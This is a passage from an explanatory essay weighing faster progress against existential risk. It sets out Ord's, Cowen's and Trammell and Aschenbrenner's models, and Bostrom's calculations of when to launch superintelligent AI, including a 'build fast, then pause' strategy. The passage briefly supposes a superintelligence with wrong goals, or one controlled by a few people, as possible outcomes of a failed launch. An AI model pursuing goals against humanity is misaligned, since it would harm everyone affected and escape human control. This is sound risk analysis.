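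A permanent increase in the growth rate is harder to justify than an advance. Ord models it by compressing the whole curve sideways, so that at 1% more speed humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left and the value of a year rises steadily from 1 to 50, with an average of 25.5. At 1% more speed, those 1,000 years of progress take about 990. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, humanity gets about ten extra years at 50 but spends about 1% less time at each earlier level, for a net gain of about 243. If the end comes earlier because progress is faster, humanity loses about ten years at the average level, or 252. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the end moves is below about 49%. If life improves quickly and then stays near its best level for most of the future, that limit falls almost to zero, because faster progress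 adds little value while an earlier end still removes good years.

### Discounting

Economists usually discount future well-being, and this can make an advance look good even when it shortens the future. With a moving end and a discount rate r, a one-year advance changes the value of the future by about

r × V − v₀

where V is the discounted value of the future and v₀ is the value of the present year. The first term is the benefit of having everything a year sooner. The second is the year that humanity loses. With log utility and a rate of 2%, V was 350 years of consumption and v₀ was 6, so the advance is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Humanity still has one year fewer, but if the end is 1,000 years away, its final year counts for only about one four-hundred-millionth as much as a year now.

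In the Forethought essay, Ord replies that the argument would then depend on impatience. Progress would be worth advancing only because society ignores the losses of the people at the end, and he thinks few advocates of progress would be happy with that defence.

Discounting also shrinks Bostrom's figure. If every year of a very long future is worth the same before discounting, one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about 0.01/r years, where r is the annual discount rate. That comes to six months at 2%, ten years at 0.1% and a century at 0.01%. Bostrom says some discounting would not change his view that delay wastes an enormous amount of value. But his figure of 10 million years requires a rate well below one in a billion per year. His more modest claim, that a point of risk matters more than any delay people are likely to cause, could still hold at a rate of 0.01%.

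The reasons for discounting money don't apply to well-being. Ord prefers to model the chance of extinction directly, because people's choices can change it. The remaining reason to discount future well-being is impatience. A person may choose one treat today over two later, though this could be weakness of will. Experiments suggest that people hardly care about timing when the benefits go to others, such as their children or future generations.

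Tyler Cowen, who co-wrote the article that gave progress studies its name, also rejects discounting well-being. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, a Conversations with Tyler episode about his book, he says that at a discount rate of 5% or 7% a year, a nickel today can be worth more than the survival of the whole world hundreds of years from now. At 5%, one life today counts for as much as 39 billion lives in 500 years. He also imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged very little. He thinks it would be absurd to take less care of them because their ship was faster.

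A rate of zero creates a mathematical difficulty, because the value of an endless future can be infinite. Bostrom concedes that utilitarians may have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people. Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures that end, however late. He adds that discounting doesn't solve it if value can grow as fast as the discount rate. In any case, the problem is not a reason to choose 2%.

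### Whether an advance can last

Another objection is that the effects of present actions fade. A policy might improve the world for decades or perhaps a few centuries, but it seems unlikely to change life a million years from now.

Ord expects the lead from an advance to last if every kind of progress moves forward together. Life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on what people have learned and built by then, not on the date itself. If people in 999 had already had everything that people had in 1000, the technology of 2025 would probably have arrived in 2024. Cowen makes a similar point about growth in the interview with Wiblin. He says that new ideas rarely disappear, and he mentions a study in which a region's success in the year 500 helps predict its success today. This shows that differences between regions can last for centuries, but it is only weak evidence that a lead for the whole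 world would.

Chance events don't necessarily erase the effect either. Suppose the chance of extinction depends only on how advanced society is. Let W₀ be the expected value of the future from today's level and W₁ its expected value from the level society would normally reach in a year. If a is the value of living through that year and p is the chance of surviving it, then

W₀ = a + p × W₁

however unpredictable everything afterwards may be. A jump to the next level gives up a but also avoids the year's danger. With a = 1 and p = 99.9%, the jump is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 years at the present level. This is a state risk. With a transition risk, the jump carries the same danger as the slower step, and humanity just loses a.

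If an advance does fade, the case for it may become stronger. Suppose the lead disappears after 200 years, when life is twice as good as now. By Ord's formula for temporary advances, one year of progress is then worth plus 1, measured in years of life at today's quality. This holds even if humanity later destroys itself with its own inventions, because a temporary advance doesn't bring that end forward. The gain is small, but it is positive. Doubts about whether advances last also don't weaken most of Bostrom's argument, because extinction is permanent.

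### Farmed animals

The argument that a moving end makes an advance harmful assumes that the present year is worth having. Ord notes that the result reverses if humanity's present value is negative. Some people think the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives, which would make that value negative. If progress will eventually end factory farming, they have a reason to skip the present year. With the present year worth −1 and the last year worth 50, a one-year advance gains 51 if the end is fixed and 1 if it moves.

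The argument works only if progress ends factory farming. Better meat substitutes and changing moral views could end it, but larger and richer populations may also want more meat. If farming kept growing and the last year was worth −10, a one-year advance would lose 9 with a fixed end date and gain 1 with a moving one. So even people who agree that the present is bad need to know where progress leads. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, Cowen listed animals as a known problem for his own argument for growth, since their interests don't track human interests in any simple way.

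### Cowen's short horizon

Cowen believes that future people matter as much as present people, yet he wants society to maximize sustainable growth, within limits set by human rights. He can combine these views because he doesn't expect civilization to last very long. In a lecture at Stanford, he guessed that it had another 600 or 700 years. In a 2020 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*, he recalled the estimate as 700 or 800 years and said it was half joking and half serious. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*, he said that even this was generous. He admits that over a long enough horizon people would care only about safety and not about growth.

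His reason is that a major war, though unlikely in any one year, will in his view happen eventually. It might not kill everyone, but it could end civilization as we know it. He doubts Steven Pinker's claim that violence is in lasting decline, because the data fit equally well with major wars becoming rarer but more destructive. Dwarkesh Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast interviewer, suggested that free societies would invent defences faster than their enemies could invent weapons. Cowen answered that destroying things is much easier than building them, and that the most likely cause of a major war is an erratic leader or a false alarm.

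Cowen's estimate is casual, but it fits the conventional hazard rate of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 693 years is 50%. He differs from Bostrom mainly in expecting the danger to continue.

With 700 years left, avoiding one percentage point of existential risk is worth about seven years of delay. An extra tenth of a percentage point of growth a year would also have time to compound, making society about twice as rich by the end as it would otherwise be. If a year of life is worth six years of present consumption and nobody discounts the future, log utility implies that this extra growth would justify a one-off extinction risk of 2.7%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, where well-being has a ceiling, it would justify only 0.05%. The short horizon restores the case for growth, but much less of it if extra wealth soon adds little to well-being.

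Cowen said on Conversations with Tyler that human life could become about twice as good and quite a bit longer, but not a hundred times better. If the last year is worth only twice as much as the present one, an advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of a moving end, one that progress brings closer, reaches 50%. A constant yearly chance of war would count as a fixed end, because progress wouldn't change it. But Cowen worries about what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000, and progress could bring that day closer.

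Cowen could also be wrong about the horizon. Suppose there is a 99% chance that civilization lasts 700 years and a 1% chance that it lasts a billion. The average is about 10 million years, so avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about 100,000 years. Cowen rejects this kind of reasoning, comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what people do. He doubts that people will settle other galaxies, because of the speed of light, and he wants a theory that works for people on Earth. But a 1% chance isn't tiny, and people insure their houses against less likely losses. Instead of averaging the two horizons, someone who can't choose between them could also divide their efforts as two groups with different aims would in a negotiation. This would leave some room for growth.

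Cowen makes an exception for space optimists, who he thinks can believe in a very long future without becoming obsessed with safety because settling galaxies would bring enormous gains. Bostrom's figures don't support this. The more people could live in space, the more humanity loses if it never gets there, so space optimists have more reason to care about safety, unless the settlements themselves would end the danger.

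In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), Cowen says he gives extinction special weight and doesn't simply maximize the expected value of civilization. He would refuse a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49. This makes him more cautious than the calculations for a 700-year horizon imply. He offers no general rule for cases where growth and safety conflict, but he thinks such conflicts are less common than thought experiments suggest, because better institutions improve both.

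## How the trade changes when only people now alive count

On the person-affecting view, the vast populations of the far future don't count, so most of the case for waiting millions of years to be safer disappears. Nearly all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive will die within a century even without a catastrophe. About 62 million people die every year, and some of them would have lived longer if better medicine had come sooner.

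Suppose that getting all medical progress a year earlier would give everyone now alive an average of five more weeks of life. They have about 40 years left, so for them the advance would be worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 0.24% (five weeks divided by 40 years). A one-year delay would have to lower extinction risk by at least 0.24 percentage points to be worthwhile for them. On the impersonal view, with a billion-year future, the limit for a one-year advance was about one in a billion. The five weeks are only an illustration, but any realistic figure would leave a huge gap between the two views.

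Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligent AI because he thinks it could cure all diseases and stop ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's first model offers two choices. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, so average life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when

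(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the limit falls to 33%.

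Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he assumes that everyone gets the treatment and that no other research would ever extend life much. He also compares launching today with never launching, whereas most real decisions would move the date by months or years.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In the next model, safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is p₀ today, people who launch after t years can expect to live for

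E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years, where r = −ln(1 − g). The first term counts the years they live before the launch. The second counts the years after it, for those who survive both the wait and the launch. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this comes out negative.

With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. In the first year, the risk falls by 5 percentage points, to 45%. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so their deaths lower expected survival by only about 1.25 points. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to 19%, because the gain and the loss from another year are then both about 2 points. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, but the time needed to reach it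 ranges from eight months for a starting risk of 20% to 13.8 years for one of 80%.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is less than five years even from a starting risk of 99%. If research achieves nothing, waiting only costs lives, and the model recommends launching at once even at a 95% risk. The longest waits come from high starting risks that research reduces slowly. For example, at 0.1% a year the best wait from a 99% risk is 58 years. (The paper's table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress, which looks like a misprint, since the formula gives 31.4.)

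When the risk is already low, the model implies that reducing it by one percentage point is worth about five months of delay. In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom valued the same reduction at more than 10 million years of delay.

Even the five-month figure is too low, because the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, so 200 million people would die in the first year. The true figure is 62 million, or about 0.8%, since most people now alive are fairly young. At that death rate, a percentage point of risk is worth about 15 months. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is roughly ten years instead of eight months. The launch-or-never model doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the average number of years people have left. But Bostrom's later models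 keep the 2.5% rate, so their recommended waits are probably too short.

### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three refinements. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits come from his tables, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Version of the model | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait from 20% risk, 10% yearly safety progress | Best wait from 50% risk, 10% progress | Best wait from 50% risk, 1% progress |
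|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, and the limit falls from 97% to 44%. So the 97% limit applies only to people who care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. In Ord's argument, discounting made an advance look better by giving little weight to the loss at humanity's end. Here it favours delay, because most of the extra years lie centuries ahead, while death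 at launch would come soon.

If life gets better after the launch, people lose more by waiting, so the best date moves earlier. The improvement can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people dislike waiting for it. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same. If quality of life doubles, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

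A better life after the launch can justify only so much haste. Even if that life were infinitely good, people should still wait whenever the risk was above 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress. With so much to gain, their main concern would be to reach the new era alive, and waiting would improve their chances.

The last refinement accounts for ten more years meaning more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life if losing meant immediate death. Bostrom uses a risk aversion of 0.26, a typical result from studies of how people value length of life. At that level and without discounting, a person would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept such a bet. This figure of 0.26 isn't comparable with the coefficient of 2 in Jones's models, which applies to consumption. The refinement lengthens most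 waits, but people still accept considerable risk. With 10% safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, for example, they launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

### Priority for the worse off

So far, everyone's life has counted equally, but prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. He gives no table for this, but his formulas show how much people's interests can differ. With a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life, someone who expects to live another ten years could accept a risk of up to 76% if the choice were now or never, compared with 34% for someone with 60 years left.

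The result depends on who counts as badly off. If the badly off are people with few years left, giving them priority favours speed. If a full life is about 70 years and anything beyond that is worth little, the young have the most to lose, and the best launch date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this second view because he thinks people see little value in living past 70 only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could end.

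He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value being alive, but it also weakens his claim that they have little to lose, because someone who would trade so little time must think that life in poor health is nearly as good as life in excellent health.

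### Reach the capability quickly, then pause

The calculations so far have assumed that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much faster once they have a system capable of superintelligence to study and it can help them. In his scenarios, risk falls by 5% or 10% a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for another year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The first 16 months of study therefore remove almost half the risk.

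This makes some months of delay much more valuable than others. Waiting a month just after the system becomes available removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk, while waiting a month before then removes less than 1%. About 5 million people die in either month. If developers built the system a month sooner and then paused for an extra month in the early phase, the launch date and the number of deaths before it would stay the same, but the risk would be about 9% lower.

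Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in five years. Launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 5% a year over those five years. If people could choose both when to build the system and when to launch it, they should build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. If the starting risk were 80%, they should instead launch it 2.2 years after the normal five-year arrival date.

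Going fast is worthwhile in that scenario only if the pause actually happens:

| Course of action, starting from a 50% risk | Years until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Build immediately and launch without a pause | 0 | 50% |
| Build at the normal pace and launch without a pause | 5 | 39% |
| Build immediately, then pause | 1.3 | 26% |
| Build at the normal pace, then pause | 6.3 | 20% |

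Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But a company that gets ahead by racing may find it hard to stop, and the pause might be too short, since he estimates current leads at a few months.

The exact lengths of the recommended pauses aren't very informative, because many of them depend on the phase lengths Bostrom assumes. In his main table of scenarios, 32 of the 44 recommended pauses end exactly when one of his assumed phases does. If fast learning lasted three years instead of 16 months, many of the pauses would probably be longer. His broader claim assumes only that people learn more from the real system than from earlier ones.

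Safety tests can also change the best launch date. In one version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, though the risk rises slightly. People are better off in both cases because developers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones.

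With better ordinary medicine, fewer people die while waiting for superintelligence. Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 10% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. At normal death rates, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If medicine had already lowered death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would last about six years. Faster medical progress can therefore be a reason to slow AI progress, even for people who care only about those now alive.

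Bostrom doesn't claim that governments can simply choose a date, because a pause might come too early, move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance suddenly when the pause ended. But he thinks the analysis also applies to measures adopted for other reasons that would slow AI slightly, such as chip export controls, taxes on data centres, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Judging these measures requires knowing whether a small delay is harmful or beneficial.

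### Objections and replies

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as a recommendation to hurry. Bostrom can answer critics that he was only working out what one ethical view implies, but Haggstrom thinks he should take responsibility for publishing that analysis first. A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper made a similar point, and Bostrom admitted that people might well misuse it this way. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different moral theories have seats. He writes in his opening note that he may never get to the impersonal analysis he left for later.

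Other critics on the forum objected that existing people care about more than their own years of life. They want their children to be happy and humanity to survive. In the paper, Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people might want to hurry for their parents and grandparents. This reply works only for concern about people already alive. As Haggstrom notes, the model gives no weight to existing people's concern for later generations, and no opposing concern cancels it out.

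Scholars and critics disagree about how much people really care about later generations. One critic pointed out that rules for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years into the future. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave debts to the next generation. Both can be right, since people can care about future generations but care less about them than about people alive now.

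Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the best wait before launch. One commenter used Bostrom's formula to test what happens if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those who come after them. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% safety progress, the best launch date for themselves is nine years away and gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they accepted 819 years instead, they could wait almost 20 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend heavily on leaving out future people.

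Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Another commenter pointed out the disturbing implication that the first model would also justify killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that this model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later ones take more into account. But like Jones's models, they still treat extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, so anyone who thinks it is worse would have reason to wait longer than these models suggest.

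Several critics said the model wrongly treats death as the worst possible result. A few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit in the first model would fall from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. In that case, people could accept a higher chance of building one.

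Critics also objected that the main results omit other ways to live longer, such as treating ageing better or freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a later launch, but noted that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen. His models include a fall in death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. Someone who expects such a fall within a few decades should favour a longer wait than his main tables give.

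Even if the calculation were right, it would not settle who may take the gamble. Haggstrom thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and would find the question absurd. He cites no survey, so this is only a guess. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. When a forum critic said that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that patients make the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. Unlike a surgery patient, though, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. The risk limits are 76% for people with ten years left and 34% for people with 60, so a date that suits one person could easily be far too risky for another.

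## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

An indifference curve shows how much danger people would accept for faster growth. They face that trade-off only if faster growth makes civilization less safe, and some philosophers and economists doubt that it does.

### Bostrom's lever

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down the large-scale development of society, including its technology, while daily life goes on at its usual pace. He uses the distinction between state risks and transition risks to work out which way to move it.

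For state risks, Bostrom would speed up progress, as long as humanity has a realistic chance of reaching a much safer era. If nuclear weapons threaten everyone until the world learns to control them, it's better to learn sooner. For transition risks, speed matters mainly because it affects preparation. Humanity has to get through a dangerous invention once, whether it arrives in 2050 or 2060, but people could use the extra ten years to get ready. He would want delay for its own sake only if some future step were sure to be fatal, because more generations could then live before it.

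In 2014 he leaned towards delay. He thought another decade at the current level of technology would add very little risk, while the extra preparation might make later steps much safer. At the conventional hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a decade's delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so delay makes humanity safer only if it lowers transition risk by more than that.

### Adding up risk by level of technology

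Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn the argument about state risks into a formal model. They assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and that society passes through the same levels in the same order at any speed. The danger can then be added up level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / Ȧ] dA

Here X is the cumulative risk, A is the level of technology, and δ(A) and Ȧ are the hazard rate and the speed of technological advance at that level. The two integrals are equal because society crosses each level once, and the faster it moves, the less time it spends there. Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any set of levels lowers the risk from them.

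Suppose society has to pass through two dangerous stages of 50 years each, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year in the first and 0.3% in the second, and is safe afterwards. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, which gives an 81.9% chance of survival. If progress were 5% faster, each stage would last 47.6 years, so society would reach safety almost five years earlier and its chance of survival would rise to 82.7%. But the second stage would also begin 2.4 years earlier, and during those years the hazard would be three times what it would otherwise have been. People alive then might well conclude that faster progress had made the world more dangerous.

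An advance removes some risk because society skips the dangers of the period it jumps over, and everything afterwards happens as before, only sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and a ten-year leap raises this to about 65.7%. A one-year advance would add about 0.065 percentage points. With a billion-year future, that gain is worth about 650,000 expected years, far more than the one year that humanity loses in Ord's case of a moving end.

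A permanent rise in growth raises the chance of survival more. If growth went from 2% to 2.1% a year, society would spend about 5% less time at every later level. In the simulation, the chance of survival would rise from 65% to about 66.3%, even if safety policy at each level stayed the same.

In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the effect of a temporary advance on risk as ambiguous. If society jumps ahead by a year when the annual hazard is 0.1% and loses its lead when the hazard is 0.2%, it skips a year at the lower rate but spends an extra year at the higher one, which raises cumulative risk by 0.1 percentage points. Ord's formula for temporary advances leaves out this added risk because it counts only quality of life.

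If the cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but it can make the catastrophe happen sooner. People who care mainly about the next few generations might therefore want slower progress, even though it doesn't improve humanity's long-term chances.

A lasting change in growth could make survival possible where it was impossible. Suppose the hazard halves each time technology doubles. If technology improves by a fixed amount each year, the hazard falls so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite, which rules out surviving indefinitely. The cumulative risk is finite if technology instead grows by a fixed percentage each year, so there is some chance of survival.

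In this model, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain as long as any hazard remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask readers to imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

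This result is about stopping forever, so it doesn't mean that a small slowdown would be disastrous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that survival is possible even if growth keeps slowing. With the parameters of their simulation, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time. Growth at the fifth power would be about 5% a year after a century and 0.5% a year after a millennium.

In the model, a higher peak in risk is a stronger reason to move through it quickly. If the hazard is 5% a year for 50 years, humanity has an 8% chance of surviving, and moving twice as fast raises that to 29%. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument for speed fails if today's risk is low and a high peak lies ahead. That would be right if humanity could stop before the peak and stay safe there, or if its chances of surviving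 the peak were so poor that most of its expected remaining years came before it.

### When the steps themselves are dangerous

The integral gives a different result if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose humanity will run ten risky experiments, each with a 1% hazard. The cumulative risk is 0.10 whether it runs one a year for ten years or two a year for five.

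Speed affects the total danger if running experiments at the same time makes each one more or less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The total danger of getting from one level of technology to another is then proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total danger doubles. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total danger.

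The real world probably contains both state and transition risks. Let k be the speed of progress relative to today's, S the cumulative state risk at today's speed, and T the cumulative transition risk at today's speed. With ζ = 2, the total is

X = S/k + T × k

It is lowest when k is the square root of S/T. With S = 0.10 and T = 0.025, that is twice today's speed:

| Speed relative to today (k) | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of survival |
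|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 | 80.9% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0.2125 | 80.9% |

The best speed depends heavily on ζ. With the same S and T, it is four times today's if ζ is 1.5 and only 1.26 times today's if ζ is 3. If ζ is 1 or less, there is no best speed, because going faster always lowers total risk.

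Going slightly faster than today's speed lowers total risk if S is larger than T, and raises it if T is larger. If the two numbers were swapped, so that S was 0.025 and T was 0.10, the safest speed would be half of today's. T includes only risk that grows with speed. An invention with a fixed 10% chance of killing everyone would add nothing to T, so it would not be a reason to go slightly faster or slower.

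This idea of a safest speed is the main change in the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. In 2024 they summarized their result by saying that acceleration usually lowers risk unless policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous enough, though they already called the effect on transition risk ambiguous. In the December 2025 abstract, they replace that summary with the claim that there is a safest growth rate, and they criticize earlier studies for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe.

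When danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, the safest growth rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", according to the new version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. This is because S/k in the formula grows without limit as k approaches zero, for any S above zero. But a positive rate can still be lower than today's, so the result doesn't directly support speeding up now.

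People who value growth should want to go somewhat faster than the safest speed. Near that speed, going a little faster adds almost no risk, so almost any benefit justifies it. How much faster they should go depends on how much risk they would accept for more growth.

### Richer societies and safety

The model so far includes no reason for advanced technology to become safe. If progress has made the world more dangerous up to now, hoping for a reversal may be wishful thinking. Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason to expect one in a solo-authored 2020 draft. Poor people want more income even if it is dangerous, but as people get richer they would rather pay for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later.

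Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Others have described similar curves for pollution. Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth raises risk in the short run but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that even short-term stagnation could do lasting harm. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, he wrote more bluntly that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. But according to the draft, catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research soon yields less and less.

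Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a simpler model in 2024. In it, technology determines the most that people could consume, A, and a planner decides what share of this, x, they actually consume. The rest pays for safety, either through spending or through bans on profitable but dangerous activities. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how quickly danger rises with technology, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can, while giving up half of possible consumption cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety ends up with half the hazard it had before.

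That works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, a society can't lower the hazard even by putting all its new wealth into safety, and can survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than 1, which means safety spending has diminishing returns.

The last condition concerns γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1, in which case well-being has a ceiling. The planner weighs the value of a little more consumption against the danger it brings. Near the ceiling, extra consumption is almost worthless but survival is still valuable, so the planner keeps cutting the hazard. With log utility (γ = 1), the hazard eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of years elapsed, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard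 settles at a constant level. The ceiling that makes people less willing to risk their lives for growth therefore also makes growth more likely to lead to safety.

The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future for the hazard to fall eventually. The simulation starts in 1949, with γ at 1.5, technology growing by 2% a year, and the planner discounting well-being at 2% a year. The hazard rises from about 0.1% today to a little under 0.2% in about 25 years. The planner gives up no consumption for safety until then, but gives up more and more afterward, and the hazard begins to fall.

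In the long run, the hazard declines by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Less than a tenth of the cumulative risk that remains today comes before the hazard peaks. The share of possible consumption that people enjoy halves about every 58 years, although consumption still grows by 0.8% a year. In the very long run, a society on this path spends almost everything it can produce on safety.

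Policy of this kind strengthens the argument for faster progress in two ways. Faster growth makes people richer sooner, so they pay for more safety sooner. It also makes the future more valuable, so a planner who expects faster growth has more reason to protect it now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare raising the level of technology with making the planner more patient, and suggest that the two can affect survival on a similar scale. With the values in their simulation, though, raising technology by 10% at every date lowers the long-run hazard by about 2%, while dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7%. Someone who could do either would therefore reduce risk more by persuading governments to value the future than by advancing technology.

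Trammell and Aschenbrenner also add policy to their model of transition risk. Once the planner is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5 this limit is 5, so an acceleration could lower risk even if haste is fairly dangerous. The result assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment can't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model exaggerates this advantage. The limit is also only 1 until the planner starts paying for safety, which takes another 25 years in their simulation of state risk. If the world is still at that stage, policy doesn't make haste any safer.

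For some hazard functions, a planner who follows this policy eventually holds consumption at a fixed level and puts all further gains into safety. Advances in technology then keep making people safer without making them any richer.

### Thorstad's criticism

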